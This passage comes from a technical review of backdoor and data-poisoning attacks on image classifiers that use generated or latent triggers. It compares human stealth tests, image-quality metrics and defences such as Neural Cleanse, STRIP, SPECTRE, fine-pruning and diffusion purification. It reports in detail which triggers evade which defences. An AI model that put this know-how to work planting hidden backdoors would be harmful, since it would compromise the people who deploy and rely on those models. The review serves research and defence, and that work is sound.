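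The difference appeared after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the victim models on a small clean set. They reasoned that clean images can't correct a model in regions that contain none. With 5% of the data poisoned and the strongest of three fine-tuning methods, DSA's ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 87.8%, while that of *BadNets* was 5.3%. On TinyImageNet the figures were 55.8% and 2.2%. Wang and colleagues report that DSA led the best rival under this method by 50 to 85 percentage points, but their tables show leads from about 30 points to nearly 100.

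One result doesn't fit this theory. The hidden-message attack of Li and colleagues wasn't designed to reach sparse regions, but on traffic signs with 5% of the data poisoned, it had an ASR of 90.1% after a milder form of fine-tuning, compared with 74.8% for DSA.

Wang and colleagues don't report the density around their triggered images or test the attack without its density terms, so the cause of the attack's durability remains uncertain. The training also rewards patterns that make a clean classifier choose the target class. Fine-tuning on clean data wouldn't remove a weakness that clean models share, so these patterns could survive it for reasons unrelated to density.

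In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, better guidance from the clean classifier evidently made the backdoor last longer. When they reduced the classifier from 1.2 million parameters to 262,000, the attack success rate before fine-tuning stayed above 99%. After one kind of fine-tuning, it was 78.7% with the largest classifier and 12.9% with the smallest.

Wang and colleagues argue that position in the victim's feature space decides whether a backdoor survives, but they derive and estimate densities over the images themselves. An image could be unusual in its pixels and still be among clean images in feature space. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) works directly in feature space and treats the backdoor as a region that patterns other than the original trigger can also reach.

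### Rare but natural

A trigger can move images into sparse regions and still look natural, because density measures how often such images occur, not whether they look plausible. For example, an unusually broad smile, the kind of rare feature that Han and colleagues chose, looks natural in a photograph but is uncommon.

A VAE's KL term keeps most codes near the centre. Under a standard normal distribution, a given number in the code exceeds 3 only about once in 740 draws. The decoder may turn such a code into a believable picture of something rare, but it was trained on few such codes, so the picture is more likely to look wrong the further the attacker moves the code from the centre.

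Rarity also limits the damage to clean accuracy. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which uses pieces of molecules as triggers, proves this for an idealised model that outputs the target class whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves like a clean one:

$$\text{clean error with backdoor} \le \text{clean error without it} + \Pr\left(\text{trigger present and } y \neq c\right).$$

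The last term is large for common features, which is why the earlier clean-image attacks lost so much accuracy.

If the sparse-region explanation is right, a rare natural feature should also survive fine-tuning better than a common one, because a small clean set would contain few correctly labelled examples of it. Neither Han and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this. An owner who suspects that broad smiles are the trigger can supply the missing examples by collecting forged faces with broad smiles and labelling them "fake", an option that pixel noise doesn't give the defender.

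## Tests of whether people and image measures notice the trigger

Papers often call a trigger "invisible" or "stealthy", but these words can mean three different things. The change may be invisible, so that a person can't tell the altered image from the original. The image may look natural, so that a person who never sees the original finds nothing odd. Or the label may look right for the picture. A flower added next to a dog as a trigger is easy to see and looks natural, but if the label names the wrong breed, someone who knows dog breeds can spot the error.

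### One poisoned image among five

Xiang and colleagues tested InvLBA, their attack on Stable Diffusion's latent code, with 20 participants. They told the participants what triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. With 200 groups per dataset, participants missed the poisoned image 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10-S, 80.43% on ImageNet-10-S and 79.45% on Cars, an average of 80.22%.

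Someone who picks at random from five images misses the poisoned one 80% of the time. The published percentages fit 4,000 answers per dataset, which means every participant judged all 200 groups. If the answers were independent, guessing would usually give a miss rate between 78.8% and 81.2%, and all three results are in that range. A person who recognised one poisoned image in ten and guessed at the rest would miss 72%, so a test of this size would have revealed even a modest ability to spot them.

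Xiang and colleagues don't say whether the clean images were photographs or came from the generator. If all five images came from the generator, the test shows that the trigger adds nothing noticeable to a generated image, but it doesn't show that people would mistake that image for a photograph.

Participants also saw only one poisoned image at a time. Every poisoned image carries the same latent trigger, so a slight tint or texture that nobody notices in one picture might stand out across a hundred pictures of the same class. Participants didn't use software, which can detect regularities that people miss.

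Xiang and colleagues report results only for their own attack. Participants missed the trigger about 80% of the time, but bored participants would have done the same. Including a conspicuous trigger in some of the groups would have shown whether the participants were paying attention.

### Studies that compared several attacks

Xiang and colleagues based their test on one in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which introduced an attack that slightly warps the image and uses no generative model. Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made an altered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people, who had learned how the attack works, judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers per attack.

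In the WaNet test, participants misjudged 28.0% of all signs, altered and genuine, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks. Guessing would give a 50% error rate, so people could often spot the bending. They caught 61.4% of the altered signs, sometimes because a round sign wasn't quite round or a straight edge curved. The 28.0% can't be compared directly with InvLBA's 80.22% because the two tests have different chance levels.

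Han and colleagues showed 22 people equal numbers of images from eight attacks on forged-face detectors and recorded how many images they flagged as poisoned. Wang and colleagues tested VSSC, which adds everyday objects to images, with 40 people and 800 answers per attack. The table gives the share of poisoned images that participants mistook for clean in the three studies.

| Trigger | Traffic signs (Nguyen and Tran) | Faces (Han and colleagues) | Dogs (Wang and colleagues) |
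|---|---|---|---|
| Second image blended in | 1.4% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| Patch | 8.7% | 38.6% | – |
| Hidden message (Li and colleagues) | – | 11.4% | 33.8% |
| Slight bending (WaNet) | 38.6% | 93.2% | 42.3% |
| Optimised latent shift | – | 88.6% | – |
| Broad smile | – | 86.4% | – |
| Broad smile and youth | – | 90.9% | – |
| Added harness (VSSC) | – | – | 58.5% |

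Figures from different columns are hard to compare. WaNet did much better in the study by Han and colleagues than in the other two, partly because their participants rarely flagged anything that looked ordinary. They flagged only 2.3% of the clean faces, while participants in the study by Wang and colleagues flagged 28.5% of the clean dogs they saw alongside WaNet images.

The study of faces was also small. Its percentages are consistent with 44 answers per attack, or two from each participant. If so, participants flagged one clean face, three WaNet faces, four to six faces for each latent trigger, and 27 faces with the patch. The latent triggers were therefore much harder to notice than the patch, but the other counts are too close to rank the latent triggers against WaNet or to show that the latent triggers look as natural as clean faces.

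Li and colleagues called their hidden-message attack invisible, but participants caught about 89% of its images in one study and 66% in the other.

### Photographs that already contain the object

Wang and colleagues asked participants to tell images poisoned by the older attacks from ordinary photographs. For their own attack, VSSC, participants instead had to tell ten pictures of dogs with a generated harness from ten photographs of dogs wearing a real one. They were wrong 51.3% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing, and flagged 41.5% of the poisoned pictures and 44.0% of the genuine ones.

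This is good evidence that the generated harness looks real. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because an inspector never sees the clean original next to the poisoned picture. But they tested only the harness, and dogs commonly wear harnesses. Participants might have been more suspicious of a red flower. The test also doesn't show whether an inspector would notice that an unusual number of dogs in one class wear a harness.

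*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports another human test, this time of an attack on models that learn from unlabelled images. Participants were wrong 49.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for an older attack called SSLBKD. Slight colour changes still made the trigger noticeable in some images.

### What the image measures compare

Most papers also use automatic measures, which are cheaper than human tests. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *DSBA* (2026) gives as

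$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right).$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the original and altered images. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a smaller change. If a faint pattern raises or lowers every pixel value by 4, the MSE is 16 and the PSNR is $10 \log_{10}(65{,}025/16)$, or about 36 dB.

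Now suppose that a latent edit widens a smile, changing 5% of the values by 60 and leaving the rest alone. The MSE is 0.05 × 3,600 = 180, and the PSNR is about 26 dB. Because PSNR depends only on how much the pixels change, the smile scores 10 dB worse than the faint pattern, even though the smile may look natural and the pattern may show up as a grid across a clear sky.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two images, and identical images score 1. An even change in brightness affects it less, but an edit that moves edges, such as widening a mouth, still lowers the score.

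Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs two images through a network trained to recognise pictures and measures how far apart the network's internal features for them are. A lower score means the images are more alike. LPIPS is closer to human judgement than counting pixel changes, but it still measures difference from an original, so a natural-looking edit that changes the content can score badly.

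All three measures compare an image with its original, but some attacks that use generated images have no original. Han and colleagues generate faces from random codes, so the closest equivalent is the face that the same code produces without the shift. For InvLBA, a comparison with the source photograph would also count the changes that Stable Diffusion makes without a trigger.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images and doesn't need matching pairs. A network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of those features in the two sets. For a single feature with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it would be

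$$\text{FID} = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2.$$

A lower FID is better for the attacker. But a set of faces that all have broad smiles could have a high FID even if every face looked natural, because ordinary faces vary more.

The distance also depends on which sets of images are compared. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of standard tests for backdoors, compares poisoned images with clean images from the target class. If the poisoned images show dogs and the target class is "bird", part of the distance comes from the difference between dogs and birds.

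### Scores under one protocol

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *DEFEAT*, scored six attacks, each on 500 test images per dataset. Their own attack, also called DEFEAT, adds a faint optimised pattern. ReFool adds a reflection, and DFST uses a GAN to change the style of the whole picture.

| Attack | PSNR, CIFAR-10 | PSNR, ImageNet | SSIM, ImageNet | LPIPS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20.06 | 32.95 | 0.9955 | 0.0062 |
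| ReFool | 18.37 | 20.42 | 0.8564 | 0.4574 |
| SIG stripes | 25.23 | 25.30 | 0.8680 | 0.0573 |
| WaNet | 19.30 | 29.59 | 0.9359 | 0.0360 |
| DFST | 16.79 | 23.01 | 0.7129 | 0.2105 |
| DEFEAT | 21.31 | 37.50 | 0.9765 | 0.0159 |

The scores often don't match what people notice. On ImageNet, the visible patch has the best SSIM and LPIPS and beats WaNet on every measure, but participants noticed patches far more often than WaNet's bending in both studies that tested them. On CIFAR-10, the stripes have the best PSNR, but viewers caught most of the striped images in all three studies. These comparisons are rough because the human studies used other pictures and sometimes other trigger strengths. DFST has low scores because a new style changes almost every pixel, so the scores don't show whether its images look natural.

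The patch does well because it leaves most of the image unchanged. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) also reports that a patch had the best LPIPS of seven triggers on all four of its datasets, and suggests that LPIPS is less sensitive to small local changes.

Image size also affects these scores. Changing a 3-by-3-pixel patch from black to white gives a PSNR of about 21 dB in a 32-by-32 image but about 37 dB in a 224-by-224 one. Such differences may explain why BadNets scores badly on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025). Scores from different papers can therefore be compared only if the images and triggers match.

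Zhao and colleagues concede that the patch beats DEFEAT on some measures but argue that the patch looks unnatural. They support this with Grad-CAM maps, which Han and colleagues also use as evidence of stealth. These maps show what the model relies on, which may differ from what a person notices.

Image measures can help set the trigger's strength within a single attack. *IU* (2026) describes a trigger that was barely visible at a PSNR of 28 dB and still had a high ASR. At 32 and 34 dB the trigger was fainter, but the ASR fell. An earlier attack had visible triggers at about 19 dB, but the new attack did not beat it on SSIM or LPIPS at 26 or 28 dB, so which attack scores better can depend on the measure.

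### Evidence for each claim

The table shows what evidence each of the main attacks has for the three claims.

| Attack | Is the change invisible? | Does the image look natural? | Does the label look right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvLBA | No test against the same image without the trigger | Participants did no better than chance | Correct label, but no test with viewers |
| Latent shifts in faces | The smile is visible by design | Participants flagged few, in a small study | False label, hard to check by eye |
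| VSSC | The object is visible by design | Participants did no better than chance with the harness | False label |
| Hidden message | Participants caught most images | Participants caught most images | False label |
| GCB | Training images are unaltered; triggered test images differ | Image measures only | False label |
| GAN blends (Turner and colleagues) | The blend is visible by design | Many images were distorted | The researchers' own inspection |

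The GCB attack relabels training images without altering them. Xu and colleagues scored its triggered test images on seven measures from *BackdoorBench*, including SSIM, FID and BRISQUE, which rates an image's quality without comparing it to an original. The triggered images scored close to clean ones. The trigger was mostly a change in colour, or in stroke thickness for handwritten digits, so it could pass as ordinary variation. Someone inspecting the training data would find no altered pixels but could notice the wrong labels, such as a frog labelled "aeroplane".

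The human studies of InvLBA, VSSC and the latent face triggers tested whether people could identify poisoned images, a different task from checking labels. Han and colleagues, for instance, asked viewers whether an image was poisoned, and a viewer could recognise a face as computer-generated and still answer no.

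## Tests against backdoor defences

Software can detect traces of triggers that people overlook. Defenders can look for these traces in the training data, the trained model or the inputs it receives. Every defence assumes something about how triggers behave, and researchers based most of these assumptions on fixed patches like the one in *BadNets*. Generated triggers violate several of the assumptions, but not all.

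### Reconstructing a small pattern

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, examines a finished model. It relies on the assumption that a backdoor leaves a shortcut into the target class, a small fixed pattern that moves almost any image there. For each class $k$, the defender searches for such a pattern $p$ and for a mask $m$ that covers as little of the image as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f(x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m),\, k\right)\right] + \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

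Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is its classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. The defender then checks whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest. Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels and the masks typically differ from the median by 15 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies the 15 by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, giving about 22. A class with a 20-pixel mask is 80 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 80/22, or about 3.6. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

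Nguyen and Tran's sample-specific triggers break this assumption because a pattern made for one image fails on others. Latent shifts also break it. For example, a broad smile changes pixels wherever the mouth is, so no single mask can reproduce it. Xiang and colleagues report that InvLBA, their latent-shift attack, passed Neural Cleanse on all three datasets they tried. Xu and colleagues also found indices below 2 for GCB, their label-only attack, which they attribute to the trigger altering the whole image.

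Han and colleagues couldn't use the index, because a detector of forged faces has only two classes and an outlier test needs more. Instead, they divided the mask size for "real", the target class, by the mask size for "fake". Their latent triggers gave larger ratios than most older attacks, so the target class stood out less. The ratio has no threshold, though, so it doesn't show whether a defender would have detected any of the attacks.

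Passing Neural Cleanse is weak evidence that an attack can evade current defences. It mainly confirms that the trigger isn't a small fixed pattern, which was already clear from the attack's design.

### Blending and distorting the input

STRIP, also from 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends a suspect image with several clean ones and records how uncertain the model's answers are. Blending normally makes the model unsure. The assumption is that a trigger survives the blending and still forces a confident answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

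$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 for one of them gives an entropy of 0.06, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.67. Low entropy is therefore suspicious.

Han and colleagues measured the entropy of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images for each attack. The pixel triggers usually lowered entropy, most clearly the striped pattern and the blended cartoon. With the latent triggers, entropy largely overlapped with that of clean images and was sometimes higher. This makes sense because a smile blended with another face no longer looks much like a smile. Xu and colleagues also found similar entropies for clean and triggered images with GCB.

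A simpler defence distorts every input slightly, in the hope that this will disable the trigger but leave the picture recognisable. Han and colleagues tested this with faces generated by Stable Diffusion. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each distortion.

| Trigger | No defence | Rotation by 15 degrees | JPEG compression | Cropping | Shrinking and enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
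| BadNets patch | 100.0% | 3.43% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Slight bending (WaNet) | 97.09% | 19.23% | 83.78% | 98.13% | 45.32% |
| Broad smile | 96.53% | 91.80% | 96.64% | 96.42% | 95.69% |
| Broad smile and youth | 96.62% | 93.13% | 96.72% | 96.51% | 96.30% |

Rotating or cropping the picture can move a corner patch or cut it off, but the smile remains. When StyleGAN faces were rotated by 10 degrees, the ASR of the optimised shift rose from 97.10% to 98.40%. Rotation seems to have made the detector miss more of the attacker's faces in general, because its accuracy on those without the trigger fell from 99.20% to 95.00%.

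Sample-specific triggers made of faint noise are much more fragile. When Wang and colleagues printed triggered pictures of dogs and photographed the prints, the ASR fell from 99.71% to 0% for Nguyen and Tran's attack and from 99.43% to 0% for the hidden-message attack. The trigger that adds a red flower still worked in the same small test. Printing every input would be impractical as a defence, but the result shows how much the faint-noise triggers depend on fine detail.

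Defenders can also distort the training images. Against GCB, this lowered clean accuracy less than distorting the test images did, but it did little to stop the attack. Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of distortion and measured clean accuracies of 91.8% to 93.0% and ASRs of 97.6% to 100%.

### Finding poisoned examples in the victim's feature space

Some defences use the victim model to filter its own training data. They assume that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in the victim's feature space. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and checks whether they seem distinct. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the examples that lie farthest along it. SCAn and SPECTRE are later versions with better statistics. SPECTRE, for instance, estimates the normal variation in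 a way that a few poisoned examples can't distort.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested all four on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images (0.3% of the set). They filtered the data, retrained the model and measured the ASR again.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
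| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Nguyen and Tran | 97.5% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| Hidden message | 95.3% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Turner and colleagues | 93.6% | 40.8% | 62.2% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| Qi and colleagues, blended picture | 76.5% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, patches | 97.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped every older attack, including the two that use sample-specific triggers. A trigger can therefore look different in every image and still have much the same effect on the victim model's features. SPECTRE removed only 0.2% of the clean images, and clean accuracy stayed at about 92%.

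Each figure is the mean of three runs, which hides how unstable the results were. Against the attack of Turner and colleagues, activation clustering removed 33.3% of the poisoned images and SCAn removed 66.7%. These figures are consistent with activation clustering catching every poisoned image in one run and SCAn in two, with both catching none in their other runs. The ASRs are also consistent with this.

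The share of poison removed doesn't reliably predict the ASR either. The spectral signatures defence removed 63.5% of the hidden-message images, and the ASR fell to 1.1%. It removed 87.8% of Nguyen and Tran's poisoned images, leaving about 18 on average, but the ASR was still 72.4%.

### When feature separation fails

Qi and colleagues give two likely reasons for the separation. The victim model may respond to the trigger so strongly that this outweighs everything else in the picture. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its ordinary task. Both effects weaken when the trigger alone no longer determines the label.

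The two attacks in the last rows of the table use this idea. SPECTRE found 6.9% of the poisoned images in one and none in the other. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly two groups separate, was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the older attacks but only about 0.1 for these two. A generated trigger is not enough to defeat this kind of defence, and it isn't necessary either, since neither of these attacks uses a generative model.

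The new blended attack had a lower ASR than the ordinary blended attack even without a defence, 76.5% compared with 89.0%. Both new attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still see some difference between them and the clean images, so a better detector might find them.

An attacker who controls training can go further and make the groups overlap, as Doan and colleagues did by training a generator and the victim model together. A user who receives only the finished model has no training data to filter and must repair the model instead.

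### Removing the backdoor from a finished model

Fine-pruning relies on the backdoor being in neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons, and retrains what remains. Natural features should be hard to remove this way, because neurons that respond to a mouth are active on every ordinary face. Han and colleagues report that the attack success rate of their latent triggers stayed high as they pruned the detector.

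Pruning didn't change GCB's attack success rate on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell at first and then rose sharply. However, Xu and colleagues describe fine-pruning as removing highly active neurons, when it actually removes the least active ones. If they pruned the highly active neurons, their results are weak evidence of how GCB performs against fine-pruning.

Fine-pruning did better against some other generated triggers. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, the defence paper from November 2025, compares nine methods when the defender has 5% of the training data as clean examples. The table shows the ASR for Nguyen and Tran's attack and for LIRA, which also trains a trigger generator, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

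| Defence | Nguyen and Tran, CIFAR-10 | LIRA, CIFAR-10 | Nguyen and Tran, signs | LIRA, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.81% | 99.98% | 97.22% | 99.91% |
| Fine-pruning | 0.32% | 0.24% | 75.58% | 7.99% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.83% | 99.93% | 33.72% | 25.95% |
| FT-SAM | 1.01% | 0.50% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| New method | 0.38% | 0.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

FT-SAM, a 2023 method, retrains the whole model without trying to locate the backdoor. FT-SAM and the new method both almost eliminated these triggers. The plain *BadNets* patch was harder to remove in several of these tests. Its ASR stayed at 100% after fine-pruning on both datasets and after FT-SAM on traffic signs.

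### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

The new method looks for what the trigger does inside the model instead of what it looks like. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image $x$ in the last hidden layer. The trigger shifts these features, but the defender can't measure the shift without triggered images. The defender therefore calculates, for each class $k$, the smallest single shift $s$ that would move every clean image into that class:

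$$s_k = \arg\min_{s} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top\left(\phi(x_i) + s\right) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k .$$

The model uses the weights $w_k$ to score class $k$, so the condition requires $k$ to score at least as high as every other class on every image.

With only two classes, the length of this shift is the largest lead that the other class has on any clean image, divided by the length of $w_k - w_j$. If the largest lead is 6 points and $w_k - w_j$ has length 2, the shift has length 3. Training with a backdoor tends to bring the boundary of the target class closer to the clean images. If the largest lead falls to 2 points, a shift of length 1 is enough.

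An unusually short shift therefore identifies the target class. To score each class, the defender subtracts the average length from that class's length and divides by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored −2.92 under Nguyen and Tran's attack, while the next lowest class scored −0.15. With ten classes, this score can't go below −3, so nearly all the variation in length came from the gap between the target and the other classes. The lowest score for a clean model was −1.48.

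The defender then retrains the model with a loss that has two parts:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(h(\phi(x_i)),\, y_i\right) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}\left(h(\phi(x_i) + s_p),\, y_i\right).$$

Here $h$ is the model's final layer, $s_p$ is the shift for the suspected target class, and $\beta$ is a weight. The model has to give the correct label $y_i$ both with and without the shift, so the trigger's effect should no longer change its answer. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.57% to 92.37% with Nguyen and Tran's trigger and from 94.29% to 92.80% with LIRA.

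This method relies on the trigger moving the features of different images in a similar way. Its success against Nguyen and Tran's attack suggests that even sample-specific patterns do this, which agrees with SPECTRE's results. A broad smile or a latent shift might do the same, but the published tests cover neither.

The researchers set the threshold at −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but at −3.5 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their clean TinyImageNet model had a lowest score of −2.45, so a threshold of −2.0 would have wrongly flagged it as backdoored. An owner with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold without knowing which models are clean.

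### Newer defences against the label-only attack

Xu and colleagues tested GCB and eight other attacks against nine defences, six of them from 2023 or later. The table gives the ASR for GCB and two attacks with sample-specific triggers.

| Defence | Nguyen and Tran | Hidden message | GCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 10.3% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| ASD | 19.8% | 7.1% | 100.0% |
| ReBack | 1.7% | 6.6% | 71.6% |
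| PIPD | 4.0% | 17.2% | 87.7% |
| MSPC | 5.3% | 21.5% | 23.9% |
| Average of all nine | 26.5% | 32.0% | 87.0% |

Only MSPC, a method from 2024, worked well against GCB. It multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, which happens more often with triggered images. MSPC lowered clean accuracy only slightly, to 91.5%. CLP, which removes parts of the network with unusually large weights, worked well on the other two triggers but had no effect on GCB.

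Xu and colleagues attribute GCB's resistance to the difference between its unaltered training images and its generated test images. This difference also helps explain why anti-backdoor learning failed, leaving the ASR at 100% and clean accuracy at only 69.3%. That defence finds the training examples that a model learns fastest and makes the model unlearn them. With GCB, the model soon assigned the triggered test images to the target class, but it learned the relabelled training images more slowly.

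Since GCB works through wrong labels, a defender might use training methods that tolerate them. Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound that shows what such a method would have to achieve:

$$\text{ASR} \ge 1 - \delta - \epsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of images like the relabelled ones that the victim model does not assign to the target class, and $\epsilon$ is the distance between the distributions of those images and the triggered test images. If $\delta$ is 0.03 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the ASR is at least 92%. Training that ignores wrong labels should raise $\delta$ and so weaken the guarantee.

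None of the five tested methods that expect random label errors stopped the GCB attack. GCB's wrong labels follow a consistent feature, so a model can learn them like any other rule. CleanLab, a program that flags labels to which a model assigns low probability, also failed, because the model was at least as confident in the wrong labels as in many correct ones.

People can still check the labels by having a second person label a random sample of the images. If an attacker has changed 0.5% of the labels in a dataset, a sample of 1,000 images should include about five of the changes, and the chance that it includes none is below 1%. It is harder to tell these changes from honest mistakes, though records of who supplied each label help. Xu and colleagues also recommend having several parties label and audit the data.

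### Cleaning images with a generative model

Purification uses a generative model to rebuild images without their triggers. It assumes that the model reproduces what is natural in a picture and loses whatever an attacker added. *DataElixir* (2023) describes a method for purifying training data with a diffusion model. Xiang and colleagues tested the method against InvLBA.

| Dataset | ASR before purification | ASR after purification |
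|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 98.27% | 78.28% |
| ImageNet-10-S | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| CelebA-S | 97.56% | 81.50% |

Purification lowered the ASR by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the attack still usually succeeded, probably because InvLBA's poisoned images have already been through a similar process. Stable Diffusion removes noise from them after the attacker applies the trigger, so only the parts of the trigger that survive denoising reach the victim. Another diffusion model may therefore preserve those parts too. Purifiers are also unlikely to remove a flower or a smile, since both are common in natural pictures.

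Xiang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after purification, so it is unknown how much purification lowers it. A purifier that adds more noise before rebuilding the images might remove more of the trigger, but would also change more of each image.

Faint pixel patterns should be easier to remove, because a defender can use a diffusion model as a filter, and detail is lost in the process. The same loss of detail hindered Lu and colleagues when they passed triggers through Stable Diffusion.

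The purifier itself needs clean training data. *DataElixir* reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images carrying the *BadNets* trigger could not remove that trigger. The model still worked on data poisoned with other triggers and didn't add the *BadNets* trigger to them. The paper suggests that a defender without trustworthy data could train the purifier on data from several sources, because it only fails if its training data contain the same trigger as the images it has to clean.

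In the earlier paper *Effect of backdoor attacks over the complexity of the latent space distribution*, Chacón and Najafirad (2020) trained a plain autoencoder on MNIST digits after adding a rectangular trigger to every image of one digit. The entropy of its latent codes rose by about 27%, a possible warning sign. New digits generated with the model also showed traces of the rectangle, even in some classes that had never carried it.

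A purifier that a defender downloads may also contain a backdoor. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in diffusion models that remove adversarial perturbations. Accuracy after purification fell by more than 80% on triggered inputs, while the models worked normally on other inputs. These models were not cleaning poisoned training sets, but a defender who uses a published model for that purpose also has reason to check where it came from.

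### Detecting poisoned speech with a VAE

VAEs can also help defenders find poisoned data. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders*, Mehlman, Shi and colleagues used one-second recordings of spoken commands. They added the sound of a clap to 10% of the recordings in one class and relabelled those recordings as another class. They then trained a VAE on all the recordings without the labels, so it couldn't learn the link between the clap and the false label that a classifier would learn.

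For each class, they encoded the recordings and divided the latent codes into two clusters. They fitted a bell curve to each cluster and measured how badly it described the other one. If $P_1$ is the curve fitted to one cluster and $V_2$ is the set of codes in the other, one half of the score is

$$L^{(1)} = -\frac{1}{|V_2|}\sum_{v \in V_2} \log P_1(v).$$

The score is the average of two halves, the second calculated with the clusters swapped. For example, if each code is a single number and both clusters have a standard deviation of 1, the score is about 1.9 when their centres are 1 apart and about 9.4 when they are 4 apart. A high score suggests that the class contains two different kinds of recording.

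The target class scored almost twice as high as the clean classes, and the clusters separated poisoned from clean recordings with 99.5% accuracy. Mehlman and colleagues removed the suspicious cluster and trained a new classifier. The ASR fell from 100% to 5%, and clean accuracy rose from 89% to 91%. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were less accurate on the same data, either missing many poisoned recordings or flagging many clean ones.

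The same VAE also usually identified the target class in attacks that were not in its training data, which covered 220 combinations of source class, target class and trigger. It separated the recordings almost perfectly in about 72% of the attacks with a clap and 62% of those with a whistle, a sound that was not in its training data. Most failures to identify the target came when the attacker used the clap and chose the "other" class, which mixes many different words and so looks like several groups even without poison.

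Neither the clap nor the whistle came from a generative model, and each was the same in every recording. These were also dirty-label attacks, so the poisoned recordings contained different words from the rest of the class. The VAE may have separated the recordings by their words as well as by the trigger sounds. Against a clean-label attack such as InvLBA, this defence would have only the trigger to detect.

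### Noise in vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, the server can add random noise to the gradients it returns, which makes them less useful to hostile clients. Lee and colleagues tested this defence on their own VAE attack, which finds the target class without the gradients, and on VILLAIN, which relies on them. The table shows the results without and with the noise.

| Dataset | ASR of Lee and colleagues | ASR of VILLAIN | Clean accuracy under the attack of Lee and colleagues |
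|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.89% → 86.88% | 53.29% → 0.66% | 97.96% → 97.97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.23% → 81.47% | 41.57% → 1.33% | 88.54% → 88.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.95% → 89.50% | 67.10% → 2.26% | 58.24% → 47.84% |

The noise stopped VILLAIN but barely affected the VAE attack. On CIFAR-10, the VAE attack's ASR fell by 4.45 percentage points, less than the usual variation of about 7 points between runs. The defence also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 10 points, and under VILLAIN it fell from 58.06% to 33.25%. Lee and colleagues' claim that a server can add noise without much loss of clean accuracy is true only for the two simpler datasets.

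This defence only makes it harder to discover the labels and does nothing against the trigger once the attackers know which samples to poison. The server could instead look for two groups of embeddings within each class, as SPECTRE does with features, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### Comparing results from different laboratories

The researchers who designed InvLBA, the latent face triggers and GCB also tested them against defences, and chose the defences and their settings. Xiang and colleagues tested only Neural Cleanse and *DataElixir*, and neither they nor Han and colleagues tried SPECTRE or the removal methods that worked well on other generated triggers.

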